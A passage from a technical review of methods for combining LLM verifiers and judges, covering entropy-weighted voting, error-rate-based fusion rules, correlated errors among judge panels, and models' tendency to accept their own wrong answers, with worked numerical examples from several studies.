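| Method | Malicious contracts caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt only | 87.3% | 6.4% | 0.904 |
| Attack-specific prompt only | 94.3% | 30.0% | 0.821 |
| Both prompts without hints | 93.0% | 9.1% | 0.919 |
| Borda count | 93.6% | 12.9% | 0.904 |
| FinDet | 92.3% | 4.8% | 0.937 |

The Borda count adds up rank points without entropy weights, so comparing against it comes closest to isolating the effect of those weights. It did no better than the general prompt alone. If its rates held on the full collection, the Borda count would catch about six more malicious contracts than FinDet and raise about 1,600 more false alarms.

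This is the best evidence for FinDet's entropy weights, but it compares the two methods at only one threshold each. A stricter threshold would also reduce the Borda count's false alarms and make it miss more attacks. Comparing false alarms when both methods catch the same share of attacks would show how much of the gain comes from better ranking and how much from a stricter threshold.

The paper also shows all six views for one malicious and one harmless contract. In both cases, entropy weights barely change the adversarial score. The malicious contract scores 0.615 with entropy weights and 0.611 with equal weights, and the harmless one scores 0.37 and 0.36. The weights range only from 0.78 to 1.63 because none of the views is close to certain. Entropy weights have a large effect only when some views are much more decisive than others.

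Hints can also give a wrong answer more weight. In the printed views, with the general information and no hint, the model assigned 85% to the two malicious labels for the malicious contract. With a hint that the contract was benign, it assigned 70% to "benign". Its entropy fell from 1.03 to 0.85, so the wrong answer got more weight than the correct one. FinDet limits this effect by pairing every hint towards "benign" with one towards "adversarial". If the model followed all four hints equally decisively, their effects would cancel out and the two prompts without hints would determine the result.

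The method's accuracy also depends on the model that supplies the percentages. Even with tuned thresholds, balanced accuracy was 0.906 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.846 with GPT-4o. All six views come from the same model, so they are likely to share errors, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Voting among overconfident judges

One might expect combining different models to help more than combining prompts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Tian and colleagues, tested this on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs covering general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The judge has to pick the correct answer in each pair, where the other answer contains a subtle error.

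Most of the 14 judges were overconfident. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 49.7% of pairs, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The error was 47 points when Tian and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model ten times and counting its answers, and 45 points when they used token probabilities. Qwen3-235B did much better, with 77.4% accuracy and an error of 12 points for stated confidence.

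Tian and colleagues then combined the judgments in several ways. Majority voting was correct in 80.00% of pairs, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence or by the square root of that confidence gave the same result. Entropy-weighted voting, which multiplies each judge's confidence by the inverse of its entropy, was correct in 81.71%.

The gain over majority voting is six pairs out of 350, too few to establish that the entropy weights helped. Tian and colleagues don't specify which distribution they take the entropy of. If it is the distribution over the two answers, a judge with 90% confidence has about three times the influence of a judge with 60%, compared with 1.5 times under ordinary confidence weighting. The rule would then rely more heavily on stated confidence, which the paper found to be inflated.

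Having a model read the judges' explanations produced a larger gain. In this method, which Tian and colleagues call LLM-as-a-Fuser, one model receives the question, both answers and every judge's choice, confidence and critique, then makes the final choice. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86.29%. The fuser disagreed with the majority vote on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them, so this gain is much less likely to be due to chance than the six-pair gain.

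However, the method works only with some models. Of the twelve models Tian and colleagues tried as fusers, four beat majority voting, one matched it and seven did worse. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, which brought accuracy back down to 49.71%. DeepSeek-R1 was correct in 76.86% of pairs when it judged alone but in only 68.57% when it also read the other judges' critiques. How well a model judges is therefore a poor guide to how well it combines judgments, so a developer would have to test candidates on examples with known answers.

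A simpler method, taking the majority of ten answers from DeepSeek-R1 to the same question, was correct in 85.43% of pairs. That is three pairs fewer than the best fuser, Qwen3-235B, and 13 more than the entropy-weighted panel. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of 14 models in this test, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the method works in general. Still, a panel that includes weak judges can do worse than one strong judge, and entropy weights don't remove weak judges that are confident.

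### Mixed results elsewhere

Entropy weights also had a small and uneven effect in a test on scientific claims. *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (Wang, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIBER, a system that prompts a model to judge whether a paper's abstract supports a claim, such as that human activity causes climate change. It uses some questions about whether the claim is true and others about whether it is false. CIBER runs each question ten times and records how often the answers amount to "support", "refute" or "neutral".

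One version of CIBER weights each group of questions by log 3 − H, which is the normalised weight multiplied by log 3. The weight is 1.10 for a group that gives the same answer every time, 0.41 for a group split evenly between two answers, and 0 for a group split evenly among all three. Another version uses the answer proportions without entropy. In both versions, a separate parameter sets the relative importance of the two groups.

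Across four sets of 60 abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT, the entropy weights raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.9% with GPT-4 and from 66.0% to 66.9% with GPT-3.5. With GPT-2, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 35.0%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. A third version, which used Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining partly conflicting evidence, was the most accurate of the three with GPT-4, at 67.7%. The entropy-weighted version was the most accurate with GPT-3.5, and the version without entropy weights was the most accurate with GPT-2.

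The gains with the newer models may come partly from a parsing problem. When asked whether the climate claim was false, GPT-3.5 sometimes began with "Yes" and sometimes with "No", but explained both times that the claim was not false. CIBER read only the first word and recorded opposite verdicts. Such contradictions raise the entropy of the questions about falsehood and so lower their weight. Entropy weighting would help here because the errors made the answers inconsistent, but it would not have helped if the parser had misread every answer in the same way.

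*LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 1* (2025) reports a clearer gain for a related method. The method combines several classifiers that detect AI-written text and gives more weight to those with lower perplexity, a measure that rises with a model's uncertainty. On English texts, the weighted combination had an F1 score of 0.746, compared with 0.715 for a plain average and 0.685 for majority voting. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. But one classifier scored 0.734 alone, so most of the gain over plain averaging only brought the combination back up to that classifier's score.

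Other systems apply inverse-entropy weights to the proposer's own reasoning. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) uses token entropy to weight the answers from several chains of reasoning. Many model providers reveal only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so the paper compares results when entropy is calculated from the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens. The number of tokens made no difference to accuracy in any of the four combinations of model and benchmark. For example, Qwen3-235B scored 83.3% on the AIME 2024 maths problems at every setting. The omitted tokens may have had too little probability to change the weights much, or the votes may rarely have been close enough for small changes to affect the result.

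### Weighting by consistency instead of entropy

A verifier's weight can also come from a check on its reasoning. Martinez (2026) tested this on multiple-choice medical questions in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*. Four copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to act as lung, heart, nerve and digestive specialists, each choose an answer, explain it and state a confidence C.

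Each specialist then checks its own explanation. The model draws four factual questions from the explanation and answers each one twice, once with the explanation in view and once without it. The inconsistency I is the share of questions on which the two answers have too few words in common. The specialist's S-score is

S = C × (1 − I)

A specialist with 90% confidence and one inconsistent answer out of four gets an S-score of 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. Each option's score is the sum of the S-scores of the specialists who chose it, and the option with the highest score wins.

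Like entropy weights, this rule can reverse a majority. Suppose all four specialists state 90% confidence. Two choose option A, but each is inconsistent on three of its four questions and gets an S-score of 0.225. The third chooses option B with no inconsistencies and keeps 0.9. The fourth chooses option C with two inconsistencies and gets 0.45. Option B wins, although only one of the four specialists chose it.

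The system also reports a final confidence, which is meant to be lower when the specialists disagree. If v is the share of specialists who chose the winning option, the formula is

confidence = v × (average S of its supporters) + (1 − v) × (lowest S of its supporters)

With only one supporter, the average and the lowest S-score are the same, so v has no effect. Option B would therefore get a confidence of 90% even though three of the four specialists rejected it.

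Martinez mostly selected questions on which the specialists had disagreed. The table gives results for 250 questions from MedQA, which describes patients at length, and 250 from MedMCQA, which mainly tests recall of facts. The single specialist is the lung specialist.

| Method | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.355 | 42.8% | 0.469 |
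| One specialist with check | 54.4% | 0.178 | 42.8% | 0.271 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.336 | 46.8% | 0.433 |
| Four specialists with check | 59.2% | 0.091 | 44.0% | 0.176 |

In both sets, the full system has a lower calibration error than the single specialist, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Part of this gain is automatic, because the consistency check can only lower confidence and these specialists were badly overconfident to begin with. On MedQA, the full system reduced average confidence from 90% to 57%, close to its accuracy of 59%. Lowering every confidence estimate by the same proportion would also have removed much of the error.

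The S-scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. With one specialist, the check lowered AUROC from 0.574 to 0.556 on MedQA and from 0.536 to 0.503 on MedMCQA. The full system reached 0.630 and 0.594, but its confidence intervals overlap those of the single specialist.

The evidence for better accuracy is weaker still. Those intervals also overlap, and the lung specialist is a weak baseline. The four specialists working alone on MedQA averaged 57.2% accuracy, the same as they achieved together without the check, and the two best reached 58.4% each. The full system reached 59.2% but took 833 minutes of computing time, compared with 116 for one specialist. Martinez did not test whether repeated sampling from one model would have worked as well given the same computing time.

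On MedMCQA, the check lowered the accuracy of the four specialists from 46.8% to 44.0%. Martinez attributes this to explanations that are consistent but factually wrong. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it with or without its explanation in view, so its S-score stays high and can outweigh a correct majority. The digestive specialist alone, with no check and no fusion, answered 48.4% of the questions correctly.

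## Weighting verifiers by reliability and shared errors

Weights based on entropy or consistency come from a verifier's own output, so they don't fall when a verifier keeps making the same mistake. A developer can instead measure each verifier's error rate on examples with known outcomes and set the weights from those rates. But even accurate error rates aren't enough to set the weights if several verifiers tend to be wrong about the same proposals.

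### Weights from measured error rates

The classical formula is the Chair–Varshney rule, which Chair and Varshney published in 1986 for combining decisions from several sensors. It starts with the odds that a proposal is correct before any checking and adjusts them for each verdict. Taking logarithms turns the adjustments into a sum:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + Σ ln(TPR / FPR) + Σ ln((1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR))

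The first sum covers the verifiers that accept the proposal, the second covers those that reject it, and each verifier has its own rates. The agent accepts the proposal if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If paying a wrong refund is nine times as bad as refusing a correct one, the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.20.

The table shows what one verdict adds when the verifier accepts 90% of correct proposals.

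| False-accept rate | Acceptance adds | Rejection adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 | ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 |
| 0.7 | ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 | ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a rejection counts for more than an acceptance because the verifier rarely rejects correct work.

Suppose 70% of the refund agent's proposals are correct. Two verifiers with a false-accept rate of 0.7 accept a refund, and one with a rate of 0.4 rejects it. Under a majority vote, the agent would pay the refund. The Chair–Varshney rule gives log-odds of 0.85 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 1.79 = −0.44, or a 39% chance that the refund is correct, so the agent doesn't pay.

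Entropy weights could make the majority even stronger. If the two lenient verifiers each put 99% on "right" and the stricter one puts 70% on "wrong", inverse-entropy weights give each lenient verifier about eleven times the weight of the stricter one. A developer can compute entropy without labelled examples, but can't tell from it that the lenient verifiers accept most wrong refunds. The Chair–Varshney rule doesn't use the confidence of each verdict, although a developer with enough examples could measure separate rates for confident and hesitant verdicts.

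Getting enough examples to estimate a verifier's false-accept rate can be difficult, because only wrong proposals count toward it. If 60 of 200 labelled proposals are wrong and a verifier accepts 24 of them, its estimated rate is 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.52. The weight given to an acceptance could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2. The rates may also change when the agent starts a different kind of task.

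Another weakness of the rule is that it assumes verifiers make errors independently of one another, both among correct proposals and among wrong ones. If the three verifiers in the first section's jury always made the same mistakes, a unanimously accepted proposal would have an 84% chance of being correct, but the rule would still estimate 96%.

### Estimating error rates without labels

If verifiers make independent errors, a developer can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Two accurate verifiers will often give the same verdict because both are usually correct, while a verifier that guesses will agree with the others only by chance.

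Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, build on a version of this idea by Jaffe and colleagues (2015). Score each acceptance as +1 and each rejection as −1. If errors are independent, the covariance between the votes of verifiers j and k, which measures how much the votes move together, is u_j × u_k, where

u_j = √(1 − b²) × (2π_j − 1)

Here π_j is the verifier's balanced accuracy, and b is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are correct, so b is zero, and three verifiers have covariances of 0.48 (first and second), 0.16 (first and third) and 0.12 (second and third). Then u₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so u₁ is 0.8 and the first verifier's balanced accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the second verifier and 0.6 for the third. In practice b is unknown, but the covariances among groups of three verifiers determine it.

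The calculation depends on two assumptions. More than half of the verifiers must do better than chance, since otherwise the same covariances could come from a panel that is mostly wrong. Any three verifiers must also make independent errors once it is settled whether an answer is correct. Language models often violate the second assumption, so FUSE tries to reduce the violation before it estimates anything:

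1. Each verifier scores many answers to the same question. FUSE converts the scores into acceptances and rejections, with a separate threshold for each verifier. Under independence, certain ratios between three-way and two-way covariances must be equal, so FUSE chooses the thresholds that make these ratios vary least.
2. It estimates each verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates from the covariances.
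3. For every group of three verifiers, it calculates the probability that each answer is correct. It then averages these probabilities over all the groups.
4. It treats the averages as substitute labels, fits a logistic regression to the original scores and picks the answer that the regression rates most likely to be correct.

The last two steps avoid the Chair–Varshney assumption that all the verifiers are mutually independent. This appears to matter in practice. Jaffe and colleagues' original method, which makes that assumption when it combines the votes, did worse than a plain average of the scores in 7 of 10 settings.

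FUSE beat the plain average of verifier scores in all ten tests, which covered two Llama models on five benchmarks, with 100 answers per question from each model and up to 33 verifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 42.3% of the larger model's answers were correct. Picking the answer with the highest average score raised accuracy to 57.6%, and FUSE raised it to 64.4%. WEAVER, which used labels for 5% of the questions, reached 64.1%. Across all settings, FUSE won 19 of 30 comparisons with methods that used such labels, tied one and lost ten.

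Labels from the wrong tasks can also mislead. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from the five benchmarks and gave WEAVER labels from either all five or only one. With answers from the smaller model, FUSE beat WEAVER by 4.3 points when the labels came from all five benchmarks and by 6.8 when they came from one.

Estimated weights help less when the verifiers are equally good or the task is very hard. On 123 olympiad problems with nine verifiers of similar strength, FUSE and the plain average both reached 63.8%. On 649 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE reached 54.3%, compared with 51.4% for the plain average and 52.1% for picking an answer at random.

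FUSE also doesn't fully suit agents, because it needs many answers to the same question (50 or 100 in these tests) or a batch of questions to pool. An agent that proposes one refund can't estimate the verifiers' error rates from that refund alone. A more serious risk is that if most verifiers make the same mistakes, their agreement looks like accuracy, and choosing better thresholds may not fix this.

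### Weights for checklist items

A verifier often uses a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "the reply names the correct amount" and "the tone is polite". Most systems give every criterion the same weight, although a verifier can judge some much more reliably than others. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights with conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with labelled past cases.

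The verifier judges each criterion six times, with six differently worded prompts and no random sampling. If five of the six verdicts are "yes", the average is 5/6, the final verdict is "yes" and the distance between them is 1/6. The developer calculates the same kind of distance for about 2,000 labelled judgments, using the correct label in place of the final verdict. The weight of a new judgment is

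weight = (1 + number of past distances at least as large) / (1 + number of past judgments)

The method then scales the weights to sum to one. Suppose 1,500 of 2,000 past judgments were unanimous and correct, 200 were correct by five to one, and 300 were more divided or wrong. Before scaling, a unanimous new verdict gets a weight of 1, a five-to-one verdict about 0.25, and a four-to-two verdict about 0.15. If 800 past judgments had been more divided or wrong and only 1,000 unanimous and correct, a five-to-one verdict would get 0.50, because unanimity would be less informative.

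The method guarantees that, if past and new judgments come from the same kind of cases, at most 5% of new judgments will be both correct and weighted at 0.05 or less, and the same holds for any other percentage. This limits how often correct judgments get low weights, but a verifier that gives the same wrong verdict under all six wordings still gets the full weight of 1. The labels determine how steeply the weight falls as the verdicts diverge, but they can't show that the verifier consistently gets a particular criterion wrong.

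Pan and colleagues report consistent gains on five benchmarks in picking the better of two answers. The potential gain from weighting criteria seems to vary a lot. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the verifier, a simpler method that weights by agreement over repeated samples raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on one benchmark and by 0.1 points on another, but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on a third.

### How many independent verifiers a panel is worth

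The usual measure of shared errors is φ, the correlation between two verifiers' mistakes. Suppose two verifiers are each wrong on 30% of proposals. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9%. If both are wrong on 18%, then φ = (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43.

The effective number of verifiers follows from the variance of an average. Record each verifier's error on a proposal as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, and let σ² be the variance of this number. The average over n independent verifiers has variance σ²/n. For k verifiers whose errors have a mean correlation of φ, the variance is

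(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine verifiers count as nine independent ones if they are uncorrelated, and as one if they are perfectly correlated. With φ = 0.44, they count as 9/4.52, or about 2.0. Adding verifiers with the same correlation cannot raise this count above 1/φ, which is about 2.3 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models took four tests of 1,000 items each. Three tests involved everyday reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For these three, 100 people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. In the fourth test,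 RewardBench, the models judged which of two answers was better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation φ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

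The best judge matched or beat the panel in every test, although a developer would need labels to identify that judge. Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than they would be if the judges' errors were independent. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Some of this correlation may come from the items rather than the models, since people disagreed about many of the items. To allow for item difficulty, Kohli calculated expected accuracies using separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. On MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. Panels of ten simulated human annotators had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, so people also share errors on these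 items, but less than the models do.

Choosing models from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the mean correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

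Kohli also tried other ways to combine the votes, but the results don't fully support the conclusion that better weights can't overcome correlated errors. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised MNLI accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, but those weights ranged from about 0.64 to 0.72, so they could break ties but never overturn a one-vote lead. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, is closer to the Chair–Varshney rule. It lowered accuracy to 70.7% on MNLI and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would have gained 6.5 points, so better weights existed, but none of the tested methods produced them.

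### When shared errors look rare

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report much less overlap between verifiers' errors. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to check single criteria against long research reports and records of coding agents' work, 2,458 cases in all. The verifiers' sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the coding records.

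These percentages depend heavily on how often the verifiers are wrong, and they aren't correlations. Suppose overlap means the number of cases both verifiers get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Two independent verifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time would then have an overlap of about 5%. If they were each wrong 32% of the time, roughly the average on MNLI, their overlap would be 19%, which is more than the 16.1% for the research reports.

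Converting the overlaps to correlations makes the studies easier to compare. If each of the three verifiers is wrong on 10% of cases, overlaps of 16.1% and 20.6% correspond to φ of about 0.20 and 0.27. Three such verifiers would be equivalent to only about two independent ones, which is still better than Kohli's panels, where any three judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 at the average MNLI correlation.

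The tasks and models also differ. Peng and colleagues used newer models and removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, while Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. Peng and colleagues' verifiers also tended to make opposite mistakes on the coding records. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. Strict verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct work and lenient ones by accepting wrong work, so their errors overlap little. An agent's operator should therefore measure the correlation separately on wrong proposals, because two lenient verifiers can share most of their false accepts even if the panel as a whole shows little overlap.

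### Reducing the effect of shared errors

One remedy is to give less weight to verifiers that tend to fail together with the proposer or each other. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured this dependence among 18 models from six families. Their first measure is how much more often two models fail the same question than its difficulty predicts, with more weight on easy questions. The second is how much more often they choose the same wrong option than that option's general appeal predicts.

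Dependence between a judge and the model it judged was linked to lower precision on that model's answers, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.46 on a separate set of maths problems. In the weighting formula, a verifier's weight is proportional to

(accuracy)^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T)

where R is its average dependence on the other verifiers, T is its dependence on the proposer, and labelled examples determine κ, η₁ and η₂. With η₂ = 1, for example, a dependence of 0.5 on the proposer reduces the weight by 39%.

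With three verifiers, accuracy rose from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2% with weights adjusted for dependence. But weights based on accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so the adjustment added only 0.1 points. It raised precision a little more, from 89.1% to 89.6%. Kuai and colleagues have stronger evidence that dependence predicts overly generous judgments than that their weights correct those judgments.

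Another remedy is to add a different kind of evidence. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs, then replaced one vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Replacing one vote can change the majority only when the vote is four to three, which happened for 16.2% of the programs, so a system can skip the tests for the rest without changing any verdict.

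Letting the test result decide the four-to-three votes raised accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. Replacing a randomly chosen vote instead gave 84.26% and left the effective number of verifiers almost unchanged, at 2.57 compared with 2.61. An average over all programs can therefore fail to show a benefit that occurs only in close votes.

However, the test results scored higher without the panel, at 87.60%, as did the best single judge, at 87.16%. Running the tests took 49 milliseconds, compared with 5.72 seconds for a judge's verdict, so there was little reason to limit their use. The tests were also a subset of those that defined a correct program, so they could never reject correct work. Checks that an agent can run in practice may not have this advantage. At least five judges agreed in 370 of the panel's 569 errors, so one new vote could not have corrected them.

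*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) checks whether verifiers share errors before relying on their agreement. Its panel of three small models judges factual claims, some of which contain a changed number or name. A developer first tests the panel on claims known to be false and looks for three signs of risk: a correlation above 0.15 between the models' false accepts, unanimous false accepts more than 1.5 times as common as independence predicts, and evidence from a statistical test that this excess is unlikely to be chance. If all three are present, the same models use a trusted reference to recheck every claim that the majority accepts, while rejections stand without a recheck.

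The table shows results for claims with changed numbers, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Each split had 150 true and 150 false claims to judge.

| Policy | False-accept rate | True-accept rate | Calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Recheck when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Always use references | 0% | 100% | 900 |

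Rechecking only disagreements misses every unanimous false accept. JuryProbe removes these, but it can't recover true claims that the panel rejected. Always using references gave the best false-accept and true-accept rates, so JuryProbe makes sense mainly if references are expensive to obtain. The perfect scores depend on references that directly contradict the altered claims. On scientific claims with references from a simple keyword search, the false-accept rate fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the true-accept rate also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

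Once JuryProbe flags a panel, it rechecks every acceptance, so its risk test is useful only if it can identify panels that don't need rechecking. It did so for claims that contradict themselves, which saved about 85 references per 300 claims and raised the false-accept rate from 0.9% to 1.3%. But Zhou and Lin constructed those claims as a control. On three existing sets of claims, the test flagged the panel in at least eight of ten splits, so it hasn't yet been shown to identify safe panels on natural data. A panel that passes can also become unsafe later. When the false claims changed from self-contradictions to wrong numbers, keeping the old test result led to a false-accept rate of 42.9%.

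JuryProbe needs labelled false claims and gives one result for the whole panel. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) instead estimates the risk of each decision without labels. Its score combines three signals: the entropy of the panel's pooled probability, the mismatch between each judge's confidence and a prediction based on the other judges, and the change in verdicts when the answers are reordered or the rubric is reworded. Pooled entropy misses mistakes that all the judges share, but reordering the answers can expose a shared mistake if it came from favouring the first answer.

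The majority vote was wrong on 34.3% of 17,325 comparisons between chatbot answers. It was wrong on 19.5% of the half of test decisions with the lowest risk scores, compared with 22.2% of the half selected by the best of four simpler measures. The score by Ba and colleagues is therefore modestly better than the simpler measures for deciding which verdicts to review. If every judge confidently makes the same mistake under every wording and order, all three signals stay low, and only outside evidence can reveal the error.

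## Whether a model catches its own errors

Self-verification is the extreme case of shared errors because the same model proposes and checks the answer. If the refund agent overlooks the customer's $10 voucher when it proposes a refund, it may overlook the voucher again when it checks. Researchers can measure how often this happens by collecting a model's wrong answers and counting how many it accepts on review. A high count can have several causes, which need different remedies.

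### Three reasons to accept a wrong answer

A verifier may be lenient and accept wrong answers from any proposer, in which case the developer needs a stricter verifier. The errors may also be ones that most verifiers would miss without more evidence, such as a search of the payment log. Or the verifier may accept its own errors more often than it accepts other models' errors that are equally hard to detect. Using a different model that is no stricter and no more capable helps only in this last case.

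Suppose models A and B each judge both models' wrong answers. The table shows what share they might accept under each explanation.

| | A is lenient | A's errors are hard to see | Each favours its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judges A's errors | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A judges B's errors | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| B judges A's errors | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| B judges B's errors | 50% | 50% | 80% |

If a researcher only has models check themselves, the results fill only the top and bottom rows. Those rows are the same whether model A is lenient or its errors are hard to see. Even 80% in both rows wouldn't prove that models favour their own errors, since two lenient models would give the same result. To separate the explanations, every model has to judge the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all the models, without knowing which model wrote each one.

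A model may favour everything it writes, right or wrong. To find out whether it does, the researcher needs to test it on correct answers as well as errors.

### Six models judge each other's errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used this design on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side of the body a finding is on. They tested six small open models on five datasets. Three were general-purpose (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three had medical training (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B).

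In the first experiment, each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers (another table in the paper gives 73%). The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4 to 92% for HuatuoGPT. Their average balanced accuracy was 55%, which implies they accepted about 81% of their correct answers. An acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.15. If a model is right 40% of the time, about 43% of the answers it accepts are correct.

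Much of this is leniency. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and, for each one, asked it to judge a different answer to the same question. Phi-4 accepted the second answer too in 187 cases. In 68 of the pairs, one answer was "yes" and the other was "no". Phi-4 accepted both answers in 63 of those pairs, although it was the strictest of the six models.

In the main experiment, each of the six models judged 20,394 wrong answers, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. Jin and colleagues then fitted a regression that estimates how readily each verifier accepts errors in general and how readily verifiers accept each proposer's errors. It also adjusts for the dataset and the question. The own-error effect is the difference that remains when the proposer and verifier are the same model, expressed as an odds ratio.

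The odds of acceptance are the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections. If a verifier accepts 50 out of 100 errors by other models, the odds are 50/50, or 1. If it accepts 80 out of 100 of its own errors, the odds are 80/20, or 4. The odds ratio is then 4, although the verifier accepts its own errors only 1.6 times as often as those of other models. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that it accepts both equally often.

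The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into an acceptance rate, assuming the verifier accepts half of other models' comparable errors.

| Verifier | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Own errors accepted, if 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 81% |
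| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 90% |

All six ratios are clearly above 1, so leniency and hard-to-see errors can't explain all of the false accepts. The practical effect depends on how lenient the verifier already is. If it accepts 90% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 98.7% of its own, a difference of 9 points instead of 40. The regression gives every question its own baseline, so the ratios apply to a single question and tend to exaggerate the gap in overall acceptance rates.

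### Favouring errors or favouring everything

In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues selected 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and again had all six models judge each one. After adjustment, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap for correct answers was 10.5 points. MedGemma had the largest odds ratio, but its gap on wrong answers was only 13 points.

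Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for one's own output can't fully explain the own-error effect, because the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). But more than half of the preference was also present for correct answers. The 7.1-point difference depends heavily on Gemma-4, whose gap was 36 points for wrong answers and 10 for correct ones. The other five models average a difference of about 3.3 points. When the comparison uses odds ratios, the difference isn't statistically significant for any single model after correction for testing six models.

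A verifier that favors all of its own answers, right or wrong, is still less useful for checking them. Suppose it accepts 80% of another model's correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.33. If both rates are 10.5 percentage points higher for its own answers, the multiplier falls to 1.28. If the rate for wrong answers is instead higher by the measured 17.6 points, the multiplier falls to 1.17.

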